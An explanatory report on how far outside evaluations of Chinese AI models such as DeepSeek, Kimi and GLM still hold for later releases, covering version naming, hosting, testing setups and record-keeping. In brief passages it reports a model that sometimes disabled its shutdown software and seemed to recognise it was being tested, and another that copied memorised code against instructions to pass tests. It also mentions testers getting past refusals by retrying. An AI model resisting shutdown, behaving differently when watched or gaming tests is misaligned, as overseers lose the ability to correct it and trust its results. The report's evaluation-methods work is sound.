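# Whether evaluation findings about a foreign AI model still hold for its next releases

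## Foreign models, the bodies that test them, and the pace of releases

Several governments and some private groups test AI models from companies in other countries, usually after release and without the developer's help. Much of this work concerns Chinese models. Each finding describes the one model that the testers ran, but the developer keeps releasing new ones, so readers have to decide how far a finding about last month's model applies to this month's.

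The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), faced this problem in September 2025. On September 30, it published findings on three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek: R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the models performed worse than the best US models and were far more vulnerable to jailbreaks (prompts written to make a model comply with a request it would otherwise refuse) and agent hijacking (instructions hidden in data that an AI agent reads, meant to divert it from its user's task).

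By then DeepSeek had released two newer models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) dates V3.1-Terminus to 22 September and V3.2-Exp to 29 September, and the company's news page gives the same dates (DeepSeek, 2026). DeepSeek made V3.2-Exp available in its app, on its website and through its API, the connection through which other programs use the model. Someone who read CAISI's findings on the day they came out and then opened the DeepSeek app was using a model that CAISI had not reported on.

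That does not make the findings wrong, because they were about R1, R1-0528 and V3.1. People who had downloaded those models could go on using them. CAISI's announcement did not address whether the findings are also true of V3.2-Exp.

### What a model's name can refer to

A language model is, in practice, a large file of numbers called weights. A version is one fixed set of weights, published or served under a name such as R1-0528. The developer makes it in two stages. Long training on text produces a base model, which can continue a passage but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions, reason at length, use tools and refuse some requests. Those refusals, and any filters the developer puts around the model, are its safeguards.

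Developers make many point releases (successors presented as updates of the same model line) by post-training an old base model again. On its model page for *GLM-5.3*, the Beijing company Z.ai attributes every gain over GLM-5.2 to post-training on the same base model. DeepSeek describes V4-Flash-0731 in its log as "only re-post-trained". The Beijing start-up Moonshot AI says Kimi K3.1 Pro is an upgrade of Kimi K3 with much more computing power spent on post-training, according to The Tribune's *Chinas Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro*.

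Version numbers are a poor guide to whether findings about one release still hold for the next. DeepSeek (2026) announced V4.1-Flash with a new architecture and new methods for the main training run, although the name suggests a minor update to V4-Flash. The two models therefore don't share a base model, which would have been a reason to expect findings about V4-Flash to hold for V4.1-Flash.

How a model reaches its users matters as much as its training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and a tester can return to a downloaded copy a year later because it doesn't change. The developer or a third party runs a hosted model and can change it or its filters without notice. Many models are available both ways. The American network company Cloudflare offered Kimi K2.6 to its customers on launch day, according to its post *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.6 now available on Workers AI* (2026).

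Developers sometimes offer a model as a hosted service before releasing its weights, or keep the weights closed. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that the model reached Moonshot's API on 23 October 2026, with a promise to release the weights by 4 November. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reported that Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship closed, unlike those of earlier flagships.

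A hosted service also contains parts that the weights lack. In November 2026 DeepSeek began offering outside programmers the kind of safety check that runs alongside the model in its own app. When the check is on, the service reviews the model's inputs and outputs and returns a refusal marker if it finds a risk. A refusal in the app may therefore come from the check, and the bare weights may answer the same question.

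One API name can cover many releases. Between December 2024 and April 2026, DeepSeek served seven versions under the name "deepseek-chat", from V3 to V4-Flash. The name "deepseek-reasoner" first referred to R1, and from August 2025 it referred to the same model as "deepseek-chat" with step-by-step reasoning switched on. For about two weeks in autumn 2025, "deepseek-chat" meant V3.2-Exp at one web address and V3.1-Terminus at another, according to DeepSeek's *V3.1-Terminus Comparison Testing*.

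Public product names are no more reliable. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers the April 2026 model, which DeepSeek called a preview. On 13 August, DeepSeek replaced it with a general release, also named V4 Pro, and claimed large gains for it. Anyone who looks up "DeepSeek V4 Pro" after that date and finds CAISI's page is reading about the preview.

One model can also appear under several names. Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft* reports that people who inspected the configuration files of Rakuten AI 3.0, launched in March as Japan's largest model, found that it was based on DeepSeek V3. Findings about V3 may therefore matter to organisations that do not know they use it.

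### Who does the testing, and what they go without

CAISI has the clearest mandate. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, and the government has also told it to assess how widely foreign AI systems spread and whether they carry security weaknesses or foreign influence. CAISI is a technical body, but its brief is political, and its DeepSeek announcement quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick calling reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". The measurements are best judged separately from such remarks. Outsiders can check some of them by rerunning the public benchmarks among the 19 that CAISI used, but they can't rerun the ones it built privately.

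The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests advanced models from any country and examined Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI in July 2026. Japan's AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024, works on evaluation methods and guidance. If Japanese flagship models are built on Chinese weights, it has an obvious stake in whether findings about Chinese models still hold for later releases.

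For the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute under China's industry ministry, the foreign models are the American ones. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported that Chinese authorities had begun work on a state-led safety benchmark.

Private organizations also test these models. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, tests DeepSeek's models. Anthropic and the security firm Irregular have each tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in simulated cyberattacks. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in the results.

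None of these bodies can count on the help a cooperating developer could give, such as early access to a model. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Testers who aren't among such partners can't start until the model is released to the public.

A testing body can rarely use the developer's own results either, because few are public. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese developers released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to the specific model, and nine had one by launch. The companies may have done more tests in private, but outsiders can't use those results.

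Outsiders also lack training details and a full record of changes. They can learn a model's size and architecture from downloaded weights, but not the data or rewards that shaped its behaviour. DeepSeek keeps a public, dated log, but its entries for new models list benchmark gains, features and prices, and none mentions refusals or resistance to jailbreaks. A reader therefore cannot tell from the log whether a safety finding still holds.

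Testers of foreign models also lack a version with the safeguards removed. A developer can lend them one so they can tell whether a model that declines a task is unable to do it or is refusing. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that in the joint UK and US test of Kimi K3, the agencies ran the closed American models with their system-level safeguards disabled. They ran only some of the tests on K3 because of how it was hosted, and the estimate of its overall ability was based on a single benchmark.

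The lack of a version without safeguards probably lowered K3's results only slightly in that comparison, since the agencies also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The effect could be serious for a model that refuses more. Once the weights are released, testers with enough hardware can partly make up for this by hosting the model themselves. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) points out that people who host an open-weight model themselves can get round its safeguards.

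A tester who relies on the public service cannot be sure that the model will stay the same during the test. According to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, Fangcun tested DeepSeek V4.1-Flash-1017 through the public API between 4 and 25 October 2026, with no private access. DeepSeek released that version on 17 October, partway through the test period. Fangcun may have spent the earlier days testing the older models it used for comparison, but readers still need to know which runs took place before the release and which took place after it.

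### How quickly the versions come

DeepSeek's log lists 14 release dates in under 22 months, from V3 to V4.1-Flash-1017, with a median gap of 37 days. The shortest gap was the week between V3.1-Terminus and V3.2-Exp, and the longest, nearly five months, came before V4.

The record of release dates is patchier for the other developers. Moonshot AI's *New Feature Release Log* dates the first Kimi K2 models, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* dates the one after them. Dates for later Kimi models come from Cloudflare's *Moonshot AI Kimi K2.7 Code now available on Workers AI* (2026) and Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Xinhua's *Alibaba unveils latest AI model with enhanced coding, reasoning capabilities* (2026) dates Qwen3.8-Max, and The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests,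 researchers say* gives the month for GLM-5.3.

The dates below are when each model first became publicly available, either as a hosted service or as weights. The table omits Qwen 2.5 through 3.7, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5.1.

| Line | Version | Date | Dated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V3 | 26 December 2024 | DeepSeek |
| | R1 | 20 January 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V3-0324 | 24 March 2025 | DeepSeek |
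| | R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V3.1 | 21 August 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V3.1-Terminus | 22 September 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V3.2-Exp | 29 September 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V3.2 and V3.2-Speciale | 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek |
| | V4 preview (Pro and Flash) | 24 April 2026 | DeepSeek |
| | V4-Flash-0731 | 31 July 2026 | DeepSeek |
| | V4-Pro, general release | 13 August 2026 | DeepSeek |
| | V4-Flash-Vision-Exp | 21 August 2026 | DeepSeek |
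| | V4.1-Flash | 10 September 2026 | DeepSeek |
| | V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek |
| Qwen | Qwen3.8-Max | 3 August 2026 | Xinhua |
| | Qwen4-Max (closed weights) | 16 November 2026 | Stan |
| Kimi | K2 | 11 July 2025 | Moonshot AI |
| | K2-0905 | 5 September 2025 | Moonshot AI |
| | K2 Thinking | 6 November 2025 | NIST |
| | K2.6 | 20 April 2026 | Cloudflare |
| | K2.7 Code | 12 June 2026 | Cloudflare |
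| | K3 (hosted first) | 16 July 2026 | Axios |
| | K3.1 Pro (hosted first) | 23 October 2026 | Willison |
| GLM | GLM-5 (technical report) | February 2026 | *GLM-5.3* |
| | GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | NIST |
| | GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | The Straits Times |

Five of DeepSeek's 14 dates fall within the eleven weeks from 31 July to 17 October 2026. That rate may not last, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* cites a Reuters report that Z.ai has delayed its release schedule because it lacks advanced chips.

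Hosted services also remove old versions, so testers can no longer retest them there. Moonshot withdrew Kimi K2.5 from its platforms on 31 August 2026, according to Moonshot AI's *Platform changelog* (2026), and requests for it now return an error. DeepSeek announced that from 14 September it would answer all requests for V4 Pro with V4.1-Flash, but dropped the plan after users objected. Under that plan, a tester who requested V4 Pro would have measured a model with a different architecture.

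### Three questions about a successor

Developers usually say that a new version is more capable than the last, although DeepSeek described V3.2-Exp as only on a par with V3.1-Terminus. Whether a version is more capable also depends on the skill. Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 more than doubled GLM-5.2's scores on benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, and that this ability grew faster than the company had expected.

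Moonshot, by contrast, removed cyber-related material from the training of K3.1 Pro, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026). Moonshot reports that the model scored 81% on the company's own cyber test, against 90.5% for a similar model trained with the material. Both companies were testing their own models, but Moonshot's result still gives testers a reason to doubt that cyber ability rises in step with coding ability.

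Capability gives little indication of whether a new release is safer than the last, because post-training can change a model's skills and its refusals in the same run. A claim that a model is safer also needs to specify the behaviour. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 may be more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open-weight models it had tested, but found in the same assessment that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing cyber exploits. Fangcun found that DeepSeek's October model did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests but still sometimes disabled software meant to shut it down.

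Whether the old test still measures the same thing is the easiest of the three questions to overlook, because scores from different versions of a test look alike. DeepSeek reported 90.6 for V4.1-Flash on version 2.1 of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, and 31.2 on version 4.0. Five weeks later it reported 42.3 for the successor on version 4.0 and gave no figure for 2.1. The successor scored 11 points higher on version 4.0, the only version with reported scores for both models, but a reader who compared 90.6 with 42.3 would conclude that performance had fallen sharply.

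Official testers also change their tests. CAISI added questions to its political censorship test between its DeepSeek report and its evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, and warned that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

A later release may also treat the same test differently. Fangcun cautioned that V4.1-Flash-1017 often appeared to recognise that it was being evaluated, so its good behaviour in the tests may not extend to ordinary use. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory, despite explicit instructions not to, and reached correct answers that way. If an earlier version had worked out the same answers, equal scores would hide a difference in the two versions' ability to solve problems neither has seen.

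## Recording exactly which model was tested

If GLM-5.3 scores higher than GLM-5.2 on the same test, a tester can credit the new model only if everything else that can affect the score stayed the same, including the prompt, the software around the model, the amount of text it could write and the computers that ran it. If nobody recorded these details for the first test, the tester can't hold them constant for the second, and the difference between the two scores has no clear meaning.

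If someone has kept the weights, the tester can sometimes make up for a poor record by running the old version again under the new conditions. This takes time and computing power, and it isn't possible for a closed model that the developer has withdrawn.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is a good worked example because its appendix describes most of the setup, and the missing details are easy to spot.

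### The files and how the tester loads them

A record of the tested model starts with a hash of its weights, which is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file's contents. Changing a single number in the file produces a different string, so two testers whose files have the same hash can be confident that the files are identical. A model's name or download page isn't enough to identify the weights. DeepSeek used "V4 Pro" for both a preview and its replacement, and the owner of a download page can replace the files on it. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face, a site where developers share model files, but its report doesn't include a hash, so anyone repeating the work has to assume that the files there haven't changed since.

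Whoever runs the model also chooses how precisely to store its weights. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion of them, which take up about 1.5 terabytes at 16 bits each and half that at 8 bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits, called quantization, makes a model cheaper to run but can change its answers. The *GLM-5.3* page links to 37 quantized models, so "we tested GLM-5.3" could refer to any of dozens of sets of files.

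CAISI ran GLM-5.2 in FP8, an 8-bit format, because Z.ai seems to serve the model to its users in that format. CAISI inferred this from a listing on OpenRouter, a gateway that passes requests to many hosts. The choice still makes sense for a finding about the model people use. Because CAISI recorded the format, a reader who disagrees with the choice can rerun the tests at 16 bits.

CAISI reran two tests for which Z.ai had published scores, to check that neither the rounding nor a configuration mistake had damaged the model. It used GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, and AIME 2026, which has competition mathematics problems, and reports that it reproduced Z.ai's results on both. According to NIST, CAISI had done much the same with DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, running the model on rented cloud hardware with the developer's recommended settings and reproducing its GPQA-Diamond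 score.

This comparison is an easy way for an outside tester to catch a bad setup, since a damaged file or a wrong setting would often lower the scores. But both tests consist of self-contained questions, so they could miss a fault that appears only in long agent tasks, and they can't show whether the tester's copy refuses the same requests as the developer's. CAISI left its AIME 2026 score out of the report, so readers can't judge how close the match was.

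### Prompts, reasoning and sampling

A chat model receives the whole conversation as one stretch of text. The prompt template is the pattern of markers that separates instructions, user messages and the model's replies. Developers train a model on a particular template, so a tester who uses a different one gives the model input in a format it wasn't trained on.

Templates can also contain default settings. In GLM-5.3's template, an option called "clear_thinking" is off by default, but Z.ai recommends turning it on for chat. Judging by its name, the option seems to remove the model's earlier reasoning from the conversation. Someone who ran a chat test with the default settings would therefore not be using the model as Z.ai recommends.

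CAISI followed Z.ai's recommendation for the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's first message. For the mathematics benchmarks, it also used a prompt from Z.ai that told the model to give an explanation, then an exact answer, then its confidence as a percentage. Without that prompt, the mathematics scores were 5–10% lower. CAISI doesn't explain why. The prompt contains no mathematical help, but it may have led the model to work more carefully, or only made the final answer easier for the grading software to find.

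An effect of that size can reverse a ranking. On SMT 2025, a set of problems based on the Stanford Math Tournament, CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 97.8% and DeepSeek V4 Pro at 95.7%. Taking 5% off GLM-5.2's score would put it behind. A tester who gave GLM-5.3 the same problems without the special prompt could also report a decline in mathematical ability that came only from the missing prompt.

Many models reason before they answer, and the caller can choose how much. GLM-5.3 has three reasoning levels, "low", "high" and "max", and defaults to "max". CAISI ran GLM-5.2 with maximum reasoning. The benchmarking company Vals AI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash at "high", so the score applies only to that setting.

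Sampling settings control how the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the model's list of likely next ones. A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common, and top-p cuts off the least likely. Z.ai changed these settings between tests of GLM-5.3, using a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 for a test of expert-level questions, and a temperature of 0.95 and a top-p of 1.0 for a test of software engineering.

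The record needs the actual value of each setting, because developers can change both recommendations and defaults, and a reader a year later may not be able to find the old values. CAISI states that it used the developer's recommended settings but doesn't list them. Vals AI gives a temperature of 1 and an output limit of 384,000 tokens for V4.1-Flash, but lists top-p only as "Default".

### Agent software and token budgets

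When a model works as an agent, a program around it carries out its commands and returns the results. The choice of program can affect the model's score more than the choice of version. *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed* gives two independent scores for the August release of V4 Pro on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Vals AI measured 54.68% with its own agent software, and the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis measured 78.7% with an open-source program called Terminus 2. Z.ai lists 87.9% for the same model on its *GLM-5.3* page.

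The three results differ by up to 33 points, although the testers may have used different settings in other respects too. On the same benchmark, Z.ai reports a gain of only seven points from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3. Anyone who took the older model's score from one tester and the newer model's from another could easily get the size of the change wrong, or even its direction.

CAISI used the standard agent in Inspect, UK AISI's software for running evaluations. It warns that its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, tend to be lower than other testers', probably because system prompts, agent software and token budgets differ. GLM-5.2's 75.3% on that test is therefore best compared with CAISI's own results for other models.

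The token budget limits how much text the model can read and write during a task. An agent typically rereads the whole conversation at every step, so the amount it reads grows quickly even when little of it is new. CAISI allows for this by counting weighted tokens:

weighted tokens = output + 0.23 × unique input + 0.02 × total input

Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and receives 1 million tokens of new text, but rereading brings its total input to 20 million. Its weighted count is 200,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 830,000. That is within the 1 million weighted tokens CAISI allowed for its hacking puzzles, even though the agent processed 20.2 million tokens.

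UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt, with five attempts per task. This number is larger than CAISI's, but the limit could be tighter if UK AISI counted tokens again each time the agent reread them. UK AISI doesn't specify how it counted tokens.

### GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench

GLM-5.2's results on the cyber benchmark ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026) show that a score can change while the model apparently stays the same. The benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. For each flaw, the model receives the patch that fixed it and tries to build a working attack. It can earn up to 16 flags for progress, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice.

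CAISI gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4 ± 0.9 in its report dated 8 July 2026. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put the same model at 24%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the later figure as 24.4%. The joint report doesn't mention the earlier score or explain the change. Chance variation between runs may account for some of it, but the setups may also have differed in several ways.

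The score also depends on how repeated runs are combined. Lee and Brumley ran each model three times on each flaw and, for their headline results, counted a flag if the model earned it in any of the three runs. The public leaderboard averages across runs instead, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Switching from averaging three runs to counting the best of them can raise the score but can't lower it. Neither government report states how many runs were used or how they were combined.

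The benchmark's software can also send the model messages during a task, telling it to keep going if it stops early or to finish up when its budget runs low. Lee and Brumley found that the effect of these messages varied widely between models. With them, GPT-5.5 built basic attack components for 22 flaws, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8 and had many more connection failures. GLM 5.1 still built components for only three flaws, but it triggered 16, up from 13.

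CAISI measured 21.4 with the nudges on, so they could explain the higher score only if it was measured with them off and they hurt GLM-5.2's performance. The results for GLM 5.1 suggest that the nudges help.

The agent software or the host may also have changed. CAISI rebuilt ExploitBench in Inspect and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The joint report doesn't specify which agency ran GLM-5.2, on whose computers or with which version of the benchmark's software.

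The joint report's main comparison doesn't depend on the answer, because Kimi K3's score of 32% is higher than either figure for GLM-5.2. The comparison with GLM-5.3 is less reliable. Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* page lists 54.4 for the new model and 24.4 for GLM-5.2. Its figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match the joint report's to the decimal, so Z.ai probably copied them.

Z.ai describes its ExploitBench setup only for GLM-5.3. It ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent program, and counted any flag earned in any of three runs. If the agencies used other agent software or averaged their runs, part of the 30-point gap comes from the setup, though probably not all of it. When Lee and Brumley switched GPT-5.5 to its developer's own agent program, it built basic attack components for more flaws but rarely got further. To find out how much GLM-5.3 gained, a tester would have to run both models the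 same way.

### The same weights on different hosts

Many organisations test an open-weight model through a company that hosts it, because they lack the hardware to run it themselves. Hosts can differ in precision, template, output limits and filters. Some services also route requests among several hosts, so the tester may not know which host produced an answer.

In November 2026, the Israeli company A Security ran into this problem while comparing how well seven models found weaknesses it had planted in web applications. Infosecurity Magazine reports that A Security's early runs of DeepSeek V4.1-Flash through one provider had heavy fallback, which normally means requests fail at their first destination and go to a substitute. A Security then pinned the model to a single provider's route. In the published results, V4.1-Flash found 93% of the weaknesses in every run, the highest rate of the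 seven.

Infosecurity Magazine doesn't report where the diverted requests went or what the early runs scored. Depending on whether the requests went to other hosts or another model, those runs mixed several setups or partly measured that other model. In either case, a record listing only "DeepSeek V4.1-Flash" would have hidden the problem. A Security also cautioned that its timings depended on the providers it used, so its results don't show which models are faster in general.

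The route a request takes to the model doesn't always affect the result. Lee and Brumley got the same capability scores whether they sent requests straight to the developers or through a gateway. Direct requests cost half as much, because the provider could reuse about 99% of the text it had already processed, compared with none through the gateway.

Safety results may depend on the host more than capability results do, because a host can add a filter that blocks harmful requests without changing the model's skills. CAISI used neither the developers' APIs nor third-party hosts for the Chinese models, and warned that tests through those services might give different results, especially for security and safeguards. UK AISI didn't use the developers' own services for GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek V4 Pro either, but it doesn't say what it used instead. Neither agency published results from the same safety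 test on the same weights at two hosts, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

### Downloaded weights and the developer's app

The record also needs to list the safeguards that were active. CAISI calls trained refusals model-level safeguards and added filters system-level ones. It turned off the American models' filters when it measured capability and left them on when it measured safety. It tested the Chinese models' safety without added filters, as they would run for someone hosting them privately. CAISI left every model's trained refusals in place.

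CAISI's safety comparison sets American services, as offered to the public, against Chinese model weights run on their own. This is useful for readers who want to know what someone could do with a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2. Even for that purpose, CAISI describes its results as a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it tried only prompts. The comparison can't show whether Z.ai's own app is less safe than an American one.

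A test of downloaded weights can't establish how the developer's app behaves. The app may have its own system prompt, filters and tools, and may already run a newer version of the model. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models it tested, but Z.ai's app might have blocked the same questions.

A test of the app has the opposite limitation. A refusal there may come only from a filter, as with DeepSeek's safety check. If the app answers, some model behind it did not refuse, but an outsider can't confirm that it was the published one. UK AISI and CAISI first published their results for Kimi K3 on 23 July, when Moonshot had promised to release the weights by 27 July, so they had presumably tested a hosted copy. Anyone who later downloaded K3 and relied on those results was assuming that the downloaded model was the same as the one tested.

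The record should also include how testers handled refusals. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused UK AISI's cyber tasks, and the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times. That is reasonable when the aim is to measure ability. But a later tester who allowed only one attempt might report that the model was less capable, or safer, when only the number of attempts had changed.

### A template for the record

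The template below covers one test of one version. Testers should write "unknown" on any line they can't fill, so that readers don't assume a default. They should also keep the transcripts so that later readers can look for scoring errors or missed refusals. Lee and Brumley published their transcripts for the publicly available models.

| Item | What to write down |
|---|---|
| Version | Full name, release date, download page and a hash of each file |
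| Precision | Number format, and who made the quantized copy |
| Prompts | Full text of the template, system prompt and any special prompt for the test |
| Reasoning | Level, and whether earlier reasoning stays in the conversation |
| Sampling | Temperature, top-p, context length and output limit, as numbers |
| Agent software | Name, version, tools and any nudges |
| Budget | Limit per attempt, how the tester counted tokens, and number of attempts |
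| Host | Own hardware and serving software, or the provider's name; whether requests could go elsewhere |
| Safeguards | Trained refusals intact or removed; filters on, off or unknown; what the tester did after a refusal |
| Scoring | Version of the test, number of runs and how the tester combined them |
| Dates | First and last day of testing, as well as the publication date |
| Setup check | A score the developer has published, next to the tester's own |
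| Transcripts | Where they are, and who may read them |

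## Finding out what changed between two releases

Once testers know which weights an old finding describes, they can look at how the developer turned those weights into the new version and choose which tests to rerun first. For GLM-5.3, only the post-training changed, so tests of refusals are more urgent than tests of factual recall. Outsiders have to piece the changes together from what the developer publishes.

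### What an outsider can inspect

Release notes are the easiest place to start. They give a date, a name and the improvements the developer wants users to notice. For R1-0528, DeepSeek listed better benchmark scores, fewer hallucinations and support for function calling, which lets the model use other software. Release notes are selective and can be wrong. In its entry for R1, DeepSeek introduces the model as "deepseek-reasoner" and then tells users that this name will give them V3.

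A technical report may explain how the developer trained the model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), for example, gives the number of training steps, the amount of text and the learning rate for one stage of training. But point releases often have no report of their own, and their model pages may cite a report about an earlier model. Unsloth's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* includes a copy of DeepSeek's model page for the August release of V4 Pro, and that page cites a report about the April preview. The *GLM-5.3* page cites a February report about GLM-5.

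A model's weights come with a configuration file that lists the number of layers, the number format and the type of attention, the mechanism through which the model draws on earlier text. The *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, in which Stanford University's research centre CRFM scores DeepSeek's disclosures about R1, credits the company with a configuration file detailed enough to reproduce the architecture. A tester can compare two such files in minutes and spot a new attention mechanism or a different model size. Post-training may not change the file, however, so two releases can have identical configuration files even if one refuses requests that the other answers.

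New markers in the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, or in the prompt template often mean that the developer has added a reasoning mode or a new format for tools. An unchanged tokenizer is consistent with a shared base model but doesn't prove it, because developers reuse tokenizers across base models. These files also affect how testers run the model. For example, V4-Pro-0813 comes without a template in the usual format, so testers have to use DeepSeek's conversion scripts.

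Comparing the weights themselves takes the most work. The tester loads both versions and calculates, for each block of weights W in each layer:

relative change = ‖W_new − W_old‖ / ‖W_old‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared numbers in the block. Identical blocks give 0, and unrelated blocks of similar magnitude give about 1.4. Small values in every layer are strong evidence of a shared base model, and values near 1.4 throughout suggest a new one. The calculation works only on blocks of the same shape. Both copies should use the same number format, because rounding also produces small differences.

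Published base models make the comparison more useful. The OSAI Index, an independent record of how open AI models are, lists DeepSeek-V3-Base as the base model of V3-0324. A tester can measure how much each release differs from that common base. This gives only the size and location of the change, so a tester can't tell from it whether a model now answers more questions about pathogens, for example.

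For closed models such as Qwen4-Max, outsiders can't inspect any of these files. They have only the company's statements and the hosted service's answers.

### Kinds of change in real releases

The table sorts some DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM releases by what their developers reported doing.

| Kind of change | Releases | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|
| Post-training only | R1 to R1-0528 | Repeated post-training with more computing power, on V3's base model |
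| | V4-Flash preview to V4-Flash-0731 | Repeated post-training, with the same architecture and size |
| | GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | Repeated post-training on the same base model |
| Reasoning modes merged | V3-0324 and R1-0528 to V3.1 | Trained the base model further, then made one model with two modes |
| Reasoning modes split | Qwen3 to Qwen3-2507 | Replaced one model with two modes by two separate models |
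| Attention changed | V3.1-Terminus to V3.2-Exp | Added sparse attention, trained all the weights further, then repeated post-training |
| New base model | V3.2 to V4 | Trained two new base models with a new architecture |

V3.1 replaced two models, V3-0324 for ordinary chat and R1-0528 for reasoning. DeepSeek told developers in its *Important Update* (2025) that it would retire both. It had also trained V3's base model on about 840 billion more tokens, mainly to help it handle longer texts. A tester should run V3.1 with reasoning switched on to check whether findings about R1-0528 still hold, and with reasoning switched off to check findings about V3-0324.

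Alibaba's Qwen3 models of April 2025 could answer with or without step-by-step reasoning. In July the company split these two modes into separate models, Instruct-2507 and Thinking-2507. A finding about an April model therefore needs to be checked on both successors, since it may hold for only one.

V3.2-Exp is harder to classify. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, the only architectural difference from V3.1-Terminus is DeepSeek Sparse Attention. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. V3.2-Exp adds a small component that quickly scores the earlier tokens and passes only the 2,048 highest-scoring ones on for full attention.

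DeepSeek had to retrain the rest of the model to work with the new attention component. The company first trained the component alone on 2.1 billion tokens, then trained all the weights for 15,000 steps on 943.7 billion tokens before starting post-training. A layer-by-layer comparison would therefore show some change almost everywhere, and it couldn't separate the effects of the new attention from those of post-training.

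A long agent task exercises the new mechanism, but a one-line jailbreak barely does, because the component can select all of a text that has fewer than 2,048 tokens. A tester with little time might start with agent hijacking, in which the malicious instruction may be far into a long document.

DeepSeek trained the V4 models from scratch. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two base models, V4-Pro and V4-Flash, with new kinds of attention, new connections between layers and a new training algorithm. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters (the individual weights) and uses 49 billion of them for each token, compared with 671 billion and 37 billion for V3.2. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on 33 trillion tokens and V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters, on 32 trillion. V4-Flash is therefore not a compressed V4-Pro, and a finding about one may not hold for the other.

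### Why a small change can alter behaviour a lot

Post-training alone can change a model's behaviour a lot, so the table's rows do not run from the smallest change in behaviour to the largest. DeepSeek post-trained V4-Flash again between April and July 2026 without changing its architecture or size. According to DeepSeek's own results, on the model page that Unsloth copied, its score rose from 7.3 to 54.4 on DeepSWE, a test of software engineering, and from 38.7 to 76.7 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find software flaws. The July release, V4-Flash-0731, beat the preview of V4-Pro, a model more than five times its size, on both tests.

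Some of that gain may come from the test setup. DeepSeek ran the July model in its own agent software, and the page doesn't specify what it used for the preview. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, the model's score without tools rose only from 34.8 to 37.8. Post-training seems to have changed the model's abilities as an agent far more than its knowledge.

For V3.2-Exp, by contrast, DeepSeek changed the attention mechanism and retrained every weight, yet found no substantial drop on its benchmarks compared with V3.1-Terminus. The two models also had close ratings on 10 November 2025 in a public arena where people vote on anonymous answers. DeepSeek used the same post-training strategy for both, which made the comparison fair and probably kept their behaviour similar.

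DeepSeek may never have meant V3.2-Exp to behave differently. Raschka, in *A Technical Tour of the DeepSeek Models from V3 to V3.2*, argues that DeepSeek intended the release to get other companies' software ready for V3.2. DeepSeek's comparison covered ability and user preference, so it doesn't show whether refusals stayed the same.

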